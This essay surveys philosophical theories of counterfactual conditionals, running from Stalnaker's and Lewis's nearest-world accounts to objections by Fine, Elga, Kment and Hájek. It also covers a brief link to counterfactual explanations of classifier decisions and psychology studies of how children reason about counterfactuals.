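# The nearest possible world, from Lewis's counterfactuals to explanations of machine-learning decisions

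## Counterfactual conditionals and possible worlds

A counterfactual conditional is a sentence about what would have been the case if something had been otherwise, such as "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." The "if" part is the antecedent and the "would" part the consequent; philosophers usually abbreviate them as A and C. People rely on counterfactuals to assign blame, learn from mistakes or work out what caused what. Someone who thinks Suzy's rock broke the window, for example, will normally accept that the window would have stayed whole if Suzy had not thrown it.

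In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the American philosopher David Lewis set out what became the best-known account of when counterfactual conditionals are true. His example on the first page is "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." The account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The actual world is the way things are. Roughly, Lewis's example is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds most like ours among those where they have no tails. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell borrowed the idea to explain decisions that computer programs make about people.

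Not every "if" sentence is a counterfactual. Lewis repeats a pair of examples from the philosopher Ernest Adams. "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is almost certainly true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, then someone else would have" may well be false, and only someone who believes a second assassin was waiting nearby has much reason to accept it. The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent can be true. A doctor might say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, as evidence that Jones did take arsenic.

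### Goodman's match

The sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match that nobody ever strikes, but it is surprisingly hard to say what makes it true.

In elementary logic, a conditional is false when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, and true in every other case. This rule makes "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" true, but only because nobody struck the match and the antecedent is therefore false. "If I had struck this match, it would not have lit" would be true for the same reason. No other rule that depends only on whether the parts are true or false does better, as *Counterfactuals* (2019) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two sentences about the singer Janis Joplin. "If Joplin were alive today, she would metabolise food" is true, while "If Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz"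 is false, given what Joplin thought of consumerism. All the parts of both sentences are false, so any such rule would have to make both sentences true or both false.

The original sentence seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room, even though a struck match won't light if it is wet or the room has no oxygen. A strict conditional, which says that whenever A holds, C must hold too, is therefore too strong to capture what the sentence means.

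The counterfactual "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" relies on unstated conditions, such as the match being dry, oxygen being present, and the wind being light. Nelson Goodman, who made the example famous in 1947, asked which facts belong among these conditions. They cannot include every actual fact, because the match did not light and the room stayed dark. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the antecedent, roughly those that would still have held if the match had been struck. But this definition uses another counterfactual, so the explanation is circular.

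The circle Goodman identified affects even simple counterfactuals. Suppose a match is dry and there is oxygen in the room, but the person watching over it wants to prevent a fire and will only ever strike it wet. Together with the laws of nature and the supposition that the match is struck, the dryness and the oxygen imply that it lights. Yet the counterfactual "if this person had struck the match, it would have lit" seems false, because the match would have been wet. To know that we can't hold the match's dryness fixed, we must already know what would have happened if it had been struck.

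### The nearest world

In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), Robert Stalnaker began by asking how a person decides whether to accept a conditional, and adapted an answer from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey. The person adds the antecedent to their beliefs for the sake of argument, adjusts their other beliefs as far as consistency requires, and checks whether they now believe the consequent. But what would have happened does not depend on anyone's beliefs, so Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, one in which the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. The conditional "if A, then C" is true if C is true in that world, and false if C is false there.

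The rule handles the match example without a list of conditions. In the nearest world where I strike the match, it is dry and the room has air, because both are actually true and striking the match does not require either to change. The match therefore lights in that world. A world in which I soaked the match overnight before striking it is further away, because it contains an additional difference that the antecedent does not require.

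Stalnaker also gave the rule a mathematical form. A selection function, f, takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns one world, f(A, w). "If A, then C" is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w). A must be true in the world the function returns. If A is true at w, the function must return w itself, since no world resembles w more than w does. The worlds it returns for different antecedents must also fit a single order of nearness. For an impossible antecedent, Stalnaker had the function return an "absurd world" in which everything is true, including contradictions.

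Many selection functions satisfy these conditions, as Stalnaker acknowledged. In the fire-watcher case, one might keep the match dry and change the watcher's habits, or keep the habits and wet the match. Goodman's question about background facts has become a question about what makes one world nearer than another. Lewis's answer was overall similarity, but the details proved difficult to work out.

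The nearest possible world differs from ours in more than a single fact. In an essay reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis tries to undo one fact, Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, and leave everything else alone. He asks whether Caesar's ambitions, the orders of the day in the camp, and the sound of splashing oars would still be the same. "Differences never come singly, but in infinite multitudes," he concludes. The most one can ask for is a world with no gratuitous differences from ours.

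### Ties, and worlds with no nearest

Stalnaker's rule requires exactly one nearest world for every possible antecedent. Lewis thought this implausible, and used an old example about two composers, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. Suppose they had been compatriots. In one candidate for the nearest world Verdi is French, and in another Bizet is Italian. Perhaps some detail of their lives makes one of these worlds nearer, but nothing guarantees it. Lewis therefore changed the rule so that the conditional is true when C holds in every nearest A-world. If the two candidates tie, it is false that both men would have been French and false that both would have been Italian, but true that they would have been either both French or both Italian.

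On Stalnaker's rule, whenever A is possible, either "if A, would C" or "if A, would not C" is true. This fits how people argue. Someone who rejects "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" replies that if Kennedy were alive today, we would be in it. On Lewis's rule both can be false, so his change gives up this advantage. Lewis answered that English speakers can also deny a "would" by saying "might not", as in "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might not have been French." If "might" is understood in this way, Stalnaker's single world allows no difference between what would have happened and what might have. Lewis also described a compromise, which used a method of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A conditional is true if it comes out true whichever of the tied worlds is picked, false if it comes out false whichever is picked, and neither otherwise.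 Then "they would have been French" is neither true nor false. Both treatments seem defensible, and they disagree only where there are ties.

Lewis also worried about what he called the Limit Assumption, on which both his revised rule and Stalnaker's depend. It says that as one considers A-worlds closer and closer to ours, one eventually reaches some that are as close as any. Let A be "I am over 7 feet tall", said by a person of ordinary height. In any world where A is true, the speaker exceeds 7 feet by some amount. There is another world where the excess is half as much, making the speaker's height closer to the actual one, and the halving can continue without end. If worlds with a smaller excess are nearer to ours, no A-world is nearest. The rule about "every nearest A-world" is then satisfied trivially, so any conditional with this antecedent counts as true, even "If I were over 7 feet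 tall, I would bump my head on the ..."

Lewis's general clause avoids this by comparing worlds without requiring a nearest one. The conditional is true if some world in which A and C both hold is nearer than any world in which A holds and C does not. It is also trivially true if there is no possible world in which A holds. In some world, the speaker is 7 feet 1 inch tall and the sky is where it always was. That world is nearer than any in which he is tall enough to reach the sky, so he would not have bumped his head. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals notes that where there are nearest worlds in which A holds, the clause agrees with the simpler rule that C must hold in all of them.

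Lewis's clause also has an odd result if smaller heights are always nearer. It makes it true that if the speaker had been over 7 feet tall, he would have been under 7.1 feet, and likewise for 7.01, 7.001 and so on without end. No possible height above 7 feet satisfies all of these statements. Lewis saw that adding "impossible limit-worlds", at which they all hold together, would restore the Limit Assumption, and he showed that this would not change any verdict about ordinary worlds. He did not want to believe in such worlds, and proposed treating them as mere sets of sentences. He also noted that smaller heights are not always nearer. A height a little over 7 feet might require a difference in one gene, while any height between that and 7 feet might require differences in many. Whether there is a nearest world therefore depends on what counts towards nearness in each case.

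### Spheres, and what happens when the antecedent grows

Lewis pictured all this as a set of nested spheres. The actual world sits alone at the centre. A small sphere around it takes in the worlds most like it, a larger sphere takes in those and some less similar ones, and so on outwards. To assess a counterfactual, start at the centre and move out to the first sphere that contains any A-world. If C holds in all the A-worlds within that sphere, the conditional is true, and nothing that goes on further out can change this. (When there is no first such sphere, as with the heights, it is enough to find some sphere that contains A-worlds and in which C holds at all of them.)

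The picture shows why adding to an antecedent can reverse the verdict. The Stanford entry gives an example about a race. If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won. If I were an Olympic athlete but had a broken leg, I would not have won. If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg but were racing a bunch of snails, I would have won. These sound consistent. In the first sphere that contains worlds where I am an Olympic athlete, my legs are sound and I win. Worlds where I am an Olympic athlete with a broken leg appear only in a larger sphere, and there I hobble and lose. Worlds where I also race snails, and win, appear only in a still larger one.

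A true strict conditional stays true when its antecedent is strengthened, just as a guarantee that covers all athletes also covers those with broken legs. A counterfactual can become false. Lewis called his conditional "variably strict" because the consequent must hold throughout a range of worlds, but that range varies with the antecedent. Worlds with a different law of gravity are irrelevant to what would happen if I let go of my pen, but they are the only relevant ones when considering what would happen if the planets travelled in spirals.

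Inferences that chain counterfactuals together can fail for the same reason. Stalnaker gives a Cold War example about J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. If Hoover had been a communist, he would have been a traitor, and if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. It does not follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian. In the nearest worlds where Hoover is a communist, he is still an American, and the worlds where he was born a Russian are much further away.

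Some philosophers still defend the strict reading, and they have good evidence from the linguist Irene Heim, who observed that the race sentences sound much worse in reverse order. Once a speaker has said that a broken leg would have cost him the race, it sounds awkward to add, "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won." On Lewis's account, both sentences should be true in either order. Defenders of the strict reading reply that mentioning a broken leg adds to the worlds under consideration, and that the added worlds remain under consideration afterwards. The dispute is still open, and Lewis's defenders explain the awkwardness by shifts in context. The dispute has limited bearing on nearness, because defenders of the strict reading must also say which worlds are added when somebody mentions a broken leg, and several of them say the most similar ones.

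Lewis also believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours and of the same kind. Stalnaker lists and examines these theses in *Possible Worlds*. One can use the truth conditions without accepting any of them, by taking a possible world to be simply a way things could have been.

### Classifiers

A classifier, a computer program that assigns each input to a class such as "approve" or "refuse", works with a far smaller range of alternatives. The input is a list of features, each a number or a category. For a loan applicant, these might be yearly income and existing debt. With only two numerical features, every possible applicant is a point on a graph, and the classifier assigns each point to a class. The line where the classes meet is the decision boundary. It may be straight or very crooked, and with more features it becomes a surface in a space with one dimension per feature. In machine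 learning, a training procedure sets the boundary by adjusting the program until its answers fit a large set of past cases. A counterfactual explanation is an answer for an applicant on the wrong side who wants to know how far away the boundary is and in which direction.

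## Nixon's button and what makes one possible world nearer than another

Lewis's rule depends on the most similar worlds in which the antecedent holds, but it does not specify which similarities count or how much. In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine showed why this matters with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." The sentence seems true, or at least we can imagine circumstances in which it would be. If no nuclear holocaust ever happens in our world, then a world where Nixon presses the button and the missiles launch is hugely different from ours, while a world where he presses it and the signal fails in the wire is almost the same. If the second world is nearer, Lewis's rule makes Fine's conditional false.

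The problem also arises in everyday cases. Suppose you reach an appointment a minute early after a long journey. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, points out that the world most like ours in which you got lost is presumably one where you got lost only slightly and still arrived on time. But "if you had got lost, you would have arrived on time" may well be false, for instance if the only easy mistake on the route was missing a turn-off, which would have led to a long detour.

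Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, agreed that a nuclear war makes an enormous difference by everyday standards, but denied that those standards decide which conditionals are true. His argument, which he credited to Pavel Tichý and Richard Hall, starts from two sentences that both seem true: "If Nixon had pressed the button, the world would be very different" and "If Nixon had pressed the button and the signal had died, the world would not be very different." Every world in which he presses the button and the signal dies is also a world in which he presses the button. If "nearest" meant "least different" in the everyday sense, the nearest button-pressing worlds would not be very different from ours, and the first sentence would be false. So the standard of similarity that determines the nearest worlds must differ from the one we use when we call a world "very different".

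### Holding the past fixed

To find the right standard, Lewis considered how people ordinarily reason about a changed present. If he were typing different words today, different words would be on the page tomorrow. It is much harder to say anything definite about how yesterday would have differed. We normally hold the past fixed and let the future vary.

Lewis took one of the exceptions from the philosopher P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. So if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel yesterday, and Jack would be his usual generous self and help. The second argument is an example of backtracking, which means reasoning from a supposed change to what must have been different earlier.

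Lewis thought the backtracking conclusion was true in the conversation that leads up to it, because counterfactuals are vague and context settles the vagueness in different ways. If Caesar had been in command in Korea, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can be right, depending on whether the speakers have in mind Caesar's ruthlessness or the weapons he knew, but nobody should give both at once. Cooperative listeners will likewise go along with someone who starts to backtrack, but they soon stop. If asked whether Jim loses anything by being proud, they will naturally say no, since Jack would refuse to help anyway, and in saying so they again assume that the quarrel happened.

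The default, which Lewis called the standard resolution of vagueness, excludes backtracking. His counterfactual analysis of causation gave him another reason to exclude it. On this analysis, a cause is roughly something without which the effect would not have happened, or the start of a chain of such dependences. If the past depended on the present in the same way, effects would count as causes of their own causes.

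The simplest way to get this result is to write it into the rule. Lewis called this Analysis 1 and noted that Frank Jackson had proposed something close to it. For an antecedent about a particular time, the relevant worlds match ours exactly until shortly before that time, then differ only as much as the antecedent requires, and afterwards obey our laws of nature. The conditional is true if its consequent holds in all of them. The differences begin shortly before the antecedent's time to allow for a transition. Without one, a match that lay still a foot from the box until the moment of striking would have to cross that foot instantly.

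Analysis 1 gives the right answer about Nixon, and Lewis thought it worked as well as anyone could ask in most ordinary cases. He rejected it as a general account for two reasons. First, it does not apply to suppositions that are not about particular times, such as "If kangaroos had no tails" and "If gravity went by the inverse cube of distance". Second, it rules out by definition any dependence of the past on the present, except during the transition. People tell apparently coherent stories about time travel, and physicists have seriously considered particles that would travel faster than light. Lewis did not think a theory of the word "if" should rule out such things. He wanted a measure of similarity that treated past and future alike but, because of what our world is like, still agreed with Analysis 1 in ordinary cases.

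### Four worlds in which Nixon presses the button

Lewis imagined a world that "may or may not be ours", in which Nixon never presses the button, the missile system works perfectly and nobody can stop an attack once it has begun. Its laws are deterministic in Lewis's sense, which means that any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. He then compared four worlds in which Nixon does press the button.

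In the first, the war world, everything matches the actual world until shortly before the press. Then a tiny miracle happens, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. He presses the button, events follow the usual laws, and the missiles fly. Such a miracle breaks the laws of the actual world but not those of the world it happens in, since Lewis held that a law has no exceptions in its own world. Analysis 1 picks out worlds like the war world, so the right measure of similarity has to place it nearest.

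The lawful world contains no miracles, but because its laws are deterministic and Nixon presses the button there, it can never exactly match the actual world, even in the remote past. We also have no reason to expect the earlier differences to be small. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* points out that banning miracles in the nearest worlds would answer Fine's objection, since no miracle could then stop the signal. But under determinism the ban would also make all of history depend on whether Nixon pressed a button, and we would know far too little to say which counterfactuals were true. Lewis concluded that a small miracle is worth accepting for a long stretch of exact match.

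In the fizzle world, which caused the trouble for Lewis's rule, one small miracle leads Nixon to press the button and a second stops the signal in the wire. This world stays very like ours, at least for a while, but never matches it exactly again. Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying an image of his finger is travelling into space. The second miracle therefore produces only an approximate match. For the war world to be nearer, an approximate match must count for too little to outweigh even a small miracle.

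The cover-up world matches ours exactly again soon after Nixon presses the button. For this to happen, the fingerprint has to vanish, Nixon's memory has to change, the magnetised grains on the tape have to rearrange themselves, the wire has to cool without warming anything around it, and the escaping light has to lose its image. Because these traces are of many kinds and spread quickly, removing them takes many different violations of law in many places, which together make up one large miracle. For the cover-up world to be further away than the war world, avoiding a miracle that large must count for more than an exact match for the whole of the future.

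These comparisons gave Lewis his ranking, with the most important consideration first:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local, simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular facts, even in matters that concern us greatly.

The war world now comes out nearest, so Fine's conditional is true. The ranking itself does not distinguish past from future. The difference comes from what Lewis called the asymmetry of miracles. One small miracle is enough to make a world depart from ours, but only a large one can bring it back to an exact match. Lewis did not think this asymmetry had to hold in every world. In a world containing a single atom, returning would be as easy as departing, and the past would depend on the present as much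 as the future does.

### Gretta's egg

The explanation fails if a small miracle can produce an exact match afterwards. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it can. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. We want the nearest world in which she doesn't crack it. Lewis would choose one where a small miracle just before 8:00 makes her put the egg back in the fridge. Elga instead starts from the actual state of the world at 8:05, moves a few molecules in the pan, and runs the laws backwards to work out what must have happened earlier.

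If nobody moves any molecules, the backward history is the actual one in reverse. The egg uncooks, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it, and together they throw it up into its shell. This requires huge numbers of particles to move in very precise coordination. Very few of the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a pan have such a past, and almost any small change to one of them produces an arrangement that doesn't. The displaced molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never form. As we go further back in time, the egg stays in the pan, cools and eventually rots.

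In this world, described forwards in time, a puddle of rotten slime lies in the pan, gradually becomes fresh, warms up, and is a cooked egg by 8:05. Then a few molecules shift, and from then on the world matches ours exactly. Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing it, but she never did. Lewis had assumed that without the event there would be no traces of it, so a miracle would have to create them all. In Elga's world, all these false traces already exist before the miracle.

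This world contains one small miracle and matches our entire future after 8:05, so Lewis's ranking gives no reason to place it further away than the world where Gretta puts the egg back. The same argument works for many ordinary processes in which entropy increases, such as glasses shattering and milk mixing into coffee.

Lewis's defenders could reply with an idea he introduced later for a different purpose. If the laws leave some things to chance, every trace of Nixon's press might happen to disappear without any violation of law. Lewis called such a coincidence a quasi-miracle. The chance events seem to conspire to produce a pattern, and he held that this makes a world less similar to ours. One of his examples, reported in Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* (2006), is a monkey that types a 950-page dissertation on anti-realism. Slime that turns itself into breakfast and a tape of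 something that never happened look like the same kind of coincidence, and Elga writes that the particles would seem to be in a "finely tuned conspiracy". If quasi-miracles count against a world even when its laws are deterministic, Elga's world is far from ours.

I think this is the best reply on Lewis's behalf, but it has a problem. Hájek asks us to suppose that twenty heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and nineteen would not. Lewis's theory then seems to imply, as in the gambler's fallacy, that if a fair coin were to land heads nineteen times, it would not land heads on the twentieth toss.

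### Coins, lotteries and explanations

Lewis could not decide whether approximate similarity should count for a little or for nothing. "Different cases come out differently, and I would like to know why," he wrote. A case from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser suggests that it should count for a little. In Loewenstein's version, from *Morgenbesser's Coin*, someone called Lucky declines to bet on heads before a fair coin is tossed. The result is a matter of pure chance, and nothing Lucky does affects the toss. The coin lands heads. Most philosophers accept that if Lucky had bet heads, he would have won.

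Lewis's ranking seems to imply otherwise, as *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* explains. In the nearest worlds where Lucky bets, a small miracle makes him do so. The effects of the bet then spread, and wherever they reach, these worlds no longer match the actual world exactly. Suppose they reach the coin, perhaps because Lucky's voice stirs the air around it, but don't influence the toss. If the coin still lands heads, this adds only approximate similarity. If approximate similarity counts for nothing, worlds where the coin lands tails are just as near, so it is not true that Lucky would have won.

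Giving approximate similarity some weight would fix this case but give the wrong result in others. Kment describes a man called Bugsy who has two coin-tossing machines. He uses the first, and its coin lands heads. If he had used the second, its coin might also have landed heads, but there is no reason to say that it would have. The similarity in outcome should therefore carry no weight here. Kment's explanation is that the bet made no difference to how the coin came to land heads, whereas using the other machine would have given the result a different causal history.

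Kment then shows that exact match raises the same difficulty, which is more serious for Lewis. A sealed box contains three random devices. When someone presses a button, the first device sends a signal to either the second or the third, and whichever receives it draws the winning lottery ticket. Only the result ever leaves the box. Suppose the signal went to the second device, and ticket 17 won. Again, there is no reason to think that ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to the third. But a world where the third device also draws 17 matches ours exactly everywhere outside the box for the rest of time, while a world with a different winner doesn't. Lewis's second criterion therefore makes the first world nearer, which implies that ticket 17 would still have won.

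Kment proposes that a fact shared by two worlds brings them closer only if it has the same explanation in both. The new draw would have a different explanation, so the resulting match outside the box does not bring the worlds closer. By contrast, if you had bought ticket 17, the draw would have come about exactly as it did, so you would have won.

The principle also deals with versions of the fizzle world. Suppose Fred files his tax return late and has to pay a penalty. In another world he files on time, but a tiny miracle in a tax-office computer leads to the same penalty. The late postmark helps explain the penalty in our world but not in the other, so the shared penalty doesn't make that world closer to ours. The same reasoning seems to apply to Gretta's egg. In Elga's world, the cooked egg and the videotape have completely different histories from the actual ones, so Kment can say, without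 any clause about quasi-miracles, that the match after 8:05 should not bring that world closer.

Lewis could not adopt the principle, because he wanted to explain causation using counterfactuals. If nearness depends on what caused what, the explanation is circular. Loewenstein notes that Morgenbesser's coin threatens any such project and argues that we should question whether Lucky would have won, since the coin might have landed differently. But it's hard to say this about every such case. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, describes a man who just misses a plane that later crashes because of chance events unconnected with him. It seems sensible for him to say, "If I had caught that plane, I would probably be dead." And even if Loewenstein is right about the coin, this does not help Lewis with the sealed box, where his theory counts too many counterfactuals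 as true.

Others have tried to say which facts to hold fixed without relying on Kment's principle. Noordhof uses probabilistic independence instead of causal independence, which might avoid the circularity. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes an approach that represents the bet, the coin and the win with equations and changes only the bet.

Kment's principle has problems, as he acknowledges, because it is unclear how much of a fact's history belongs to its explanation. Suppose a king tosses a coin the day after someone poisons a would-be assassin. The poisoning is part of the reason the toss took place. But if a different enemy had given the poison, the coin would presumably still have landed the same way, so the explanation should not include everything that kept the king alive. Suppose instead that it includes only what directly produced the fact,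 and that Nixon's missile system sometimes fails by chance. If the signal fizzles out, ordinary life in Moscow and London continues, produced by the same things as in our world. All of that would count as relevant similarity, so the world where the signal fizzles out would again be nearer than the world where war breaks out. This gap is serious, but Kment regards his principle as an approximation, and the sealed box still suggests that something like it is needed.

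### A click at midnight

One of the difficulties Kment admits affects both his theory and Lewis's. Suppose you left your coat in a bar last night, and two potential thieves passed it, one at ten and one at midnight. Each might have taken it, but neither did. There seems to be no reason to say that if someone had stolen the coat, the theft would have happened at midnight. But a world where the theft happens at midnight matches ours for two hours longer than one where it happens at ten, so both Lewis and Kment have to count it as nearer.

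Hájek makes the example more extreme. Suppose that he never clicked his fingers last year, where the year includes its final midnight. Lewis's second criterion implies that if he had clicked them at some time that year, he would have done so on the last stroke of midnight. The same goes for everyone else who never clicked their fingers, so if they all had, billions of people would have clicked in unison at midnight.

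With radioactive decay, the nearest possibility can be the least probable. Suppose a tritium atom did not decay last year. At the start of the year, it was slightly less likely to decay in any given second than in the one before, so the final second was the least likely time for it to decay. Lewis's criterion still implies that if the atom had decayed last year, it would have done so in the final second.

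A defender of Lewis could drop the requirement to maximise exact match. When Lewis compared the war world with the lawful one, he concluded only that "a lot of" exact match was worth a small miracle. If any sufficiently long stretch is as good as any other, all the possible times for the click can tie, and so can the two thefts. This change seems sensible, although someone would have to specify how long is long enough. The theory would no longer imply that the atom would have decayed in the final second. But it still wouldn't explain why the atom would have been more likely to decay in January than in December, because an order of nearness doesn't give the probabilities of tied worlds.

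Hájek thinks that changing the notion of similarity will not be enough, because considering only the most similar worlds is also a problem. Any theory that considers only the top-ranked worlds ignores the rest, however it ranks them. Suppose that Rome is easier for us to reach than Baghdad, so that the worlds where we are in Rome are nearer. If only the nearest worlds matter, "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is true, but nearly everyone Hájek has asked says it is false.

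One reply is that the problem comes from the word "or", which leads people to hear two conditionals, one about each city. Conditionals with "or" do not always work like that. "If Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it would have joined the Axis" can be true, but nobody infers from it that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Hájek answers with an example that avoids "or". Rome is on the Tiber and Baghdad is on the Tigris, yet "If we were in a great ancient city on a river beginning with 'Ti', we would be in Italy" still sounds false to most people he has asked. I think Lewis's defenders do better to reply that context can make the two cities equally near. Someone who mentions both normally treats both as relevant, and the conditional is then false under Lewis's own rule for ties. For chancy events, Hájek objects that if every outcome with some chance of happening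 has to be among the nearest, chance determines which worlds are nearest and similarity is unnecessary.

Hájek would therefore replace similarity with chance. On his account, "if A, would C" is true when the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before A would have happened. The finger-clicks and the atom then cause no trouble. But a great many counterfactuals that we normally think are true become false, such as "if you had let go of the cup, it would have fallen". There was a tiny chance that a gust of air would hold the cup up, so according to Hájek it is true only that the cup would very probably have fallen.

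A lower threshold would preserve the claim that the cup would fall. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb requires only that the chance be very high. But then a thousand consequents could each pass the test while their conjunction failed it, so we could no longer always combine "if A, would B" and "if A, would C" into "if A, would B and C". Morgenbesser's coin is also a problem for Hájek. Just before Lucky's decision, the chance of his winning if he bet heads was one half, so on Hájek's view it is false that he would have won. Ahmed notes in *Out of the Closet* that such cases appear to refute the closely related suppositional theory of counterfactuals. Hájek's examples seem to me to show that Lewis's second criterion is wrong as it stands, but his chance requirement is not obviously a better replacement, since it makes the claim about the cup false.

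### Verdicts first, similarity second

Lewis's defenders can keep adjusting the measure of similarity because of how he arrived at it. He took the truth of Fine's conditional as given and asked what nearness would have to be like for his rule to count it as true. Lewis wrote that we must use what we know about counterfactuals to discover the right kind of similarity, and "not the other way around".

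Hájek complains that if similarity is just an unspecified ordering, the theory makes no predictions about particular conditionals and deserves no credit for matching our judgments about them. This is a fair criticism of the bare rule, which Lewis himself called "only a skeleton". He said that what we can test is the rule together with a particular measure of similarity. With Lewis's four criteria, the rule does make predictions. He designed the criteria to fit the Nixon case, but they also give a definite answer about the sealed lottery box, and that answer appears to be wrong.

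In Lewis's view, the measure is still one of similarity because it combines many respects in which worlds can be alike, though some may have no weight. He gave the example of comparing Wittgenstein's philosophical writings with Heidegger's, where the ratio of vowels to consonants is a real respect of comparison but has no weight. When we ask what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button, the survival of civilisation counts for little or nothing in deciding which world is nearest, and for less than a few neurons firing out of turn.

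## A dirty floor, remembered events and whether people reason to the nearest world

Lewis and his critics mostly tested their theories against their own judgments. Psychologists have put counterfactual questions to other people, including small children. In one of the best-known studies, from 1996, Paul Harris and colleagues showed children a puppet called Carol, who walked across a clean floor in dirty shoes and left footprints. They then asked whether the floor would be clean or dirty if Carol had taken her shoes off. Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner (2014) report in *Basic Conditional Reasoning* that 75% of three-year-olds and 87% of four-year-olds said it would be clean, and that Harris's team concluded that children of this age can typically reason counterfactually.

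But a child can get this answer without considering what actually happened, just by knowing that people without dirty shoes don't make floors dirty. Rafetseder, Schwitalla and Perner (2013), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, therefore used a version in which a second puppet, Max, also dirties the floor. If Carol had taken her shoes off, the floor would still be dirty because of Max. Adolescents and adults gave this answer, but five-year-olds gave it in only 18% of cases, and children aged 7 to 10 in about half.

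Another of these stories is about Marie, who gets soaked by rain on her way to the swimming pool and then jumps in. If it hadn't rained, would she be wet or dry? Most young children say dry, as if they had forgotten the pool. By age 12, 88% of answers are "wet".

In their review *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2014), Rafetseder and Perner say the younger children lack the "nearest possible world constraint", which they credit to Lewis. Under this constraint, a reasoner changes only the facts that depend, logically or causally, on the supposition. This is closer to Kment's principle than to Lewis's own view, because Lewis ranks worlds without mentioning causes. The difference doesn't matter for Carol and Max. On Lewis's account, a small miracle makes Carol take her shoes off, the usual laws then apply, and Max walks in as before. The task can show whether someone holds Max's footprints fixed,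 but not whether Lewis or Kment is right about why they should.

### Sweets on the top shelf

An earlier experiment in *Counterfactual reasoning* (Rafetseder, Cristi-Vargas and Perner, 2010) shows more clearly what children do instead. A mother puts sweets on either a top shelf or a bottom one. Her tall son can reach both, but her small daughter can reach only the bottom one. Whichever child gets the sweets takes them to their own room. In the important trials, the mother uses the top shelf and the boy takes the sweets to his room. The experimenter then asks where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead.

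Adults all say the sweets would still be on the top shelf. Children between about three and nearly six got the question wrong 94% of the time, and 39 of their 66 wrong answers put the sweets in the girl's room. Yet most of them understood that the shelf mattered. When the mother had put the sweets on the top shelf and nobody had come yet, they could usually say what would happen if the girl came looking. They also did well on the counterfactual question when the sweets had been on the bottom shelf, where "the girl's room" is correct.

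Leahy and colleagues describe the difference using Lewis's spheres. An adult first finds the worlds most like ours in which everything in the story happens, including that the mother used the top shelf and that the boy came. The supposition that the girl came instead contradicts the story, so the adult must draw new spheres, centred on the story's worlds, and move outwards to the first worlds where the girl comes. In those worlds the sweets are still on the top shelf.

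A young child keeps only the lasting features of the story, such as the girl's height and what she does with any sweets she finds, and drops what happened only in this episode, including the mother's choice of shelf. The supposition then contradicts nothing, so the child needs no new spheres. The child considers the worlds most like ours in which those lasting features hold and the girl comes for sweets. Leahy and colleagues call this basic conditional reasoning. On their description, the child also goes to a nearest world, but measures nearness from how things usually are rather than from what has just happened.

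This explains the dirty floor well, but the sweets less well. If children forgot which shelf the mother had used, the rules of the story wouldn't tell them where the sweets would be, because the girl can take them only from the bottom shelf. It isn't obvious why so many chose her room, and the other 27 wrong answers named somewhere else. Leahy and colleagues offer a logical description of the answers and leave open how the mind produces them, without claiming that anybody searches through spheres.

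A general difficulty keeping the story in mind is unlikely to be the whole reason the younger children gave wrong answers. Rafetseder and Perner argue that the top-shelf and bottom-shelf questions are about equally long and complicated, yet the children had trouble only with the first. They also cite a study in which children who respected the constraint did no better on tests of memory and self-control than children who didn't. Drawing on the actual events could still take extra effort, which is roughly what one would expect from the account with two sets of spheres.

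### Would Max have taken his shoes off too?

Nyhout, Henke and Ganea (2017), in *Children's Counterfactual Reasoning About Causally Overdetermined Events*, raise a more serious objection to the dirty-floor task. Two children who come in together may well do the same thing at the door, so if one had taken her shoes off, perhaps the other would have too. A child who thinks so should answer "clean", and the experimenters would mark that answer wrong even though it respects the nearest-world constraint.

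To test this, they told 98 children aged 6 to 8 stories based on the earlier ones. In one version of the floor story, Susie (their name for Carol) and Max come in together. In the other, Susie comes in for some juice, and Max runs in later for a bandage. The children who heard stories with separate events did better than chance, while those who heard the original kind of story did not. The first group's odds of a higher score were 2.7 times the second group's.

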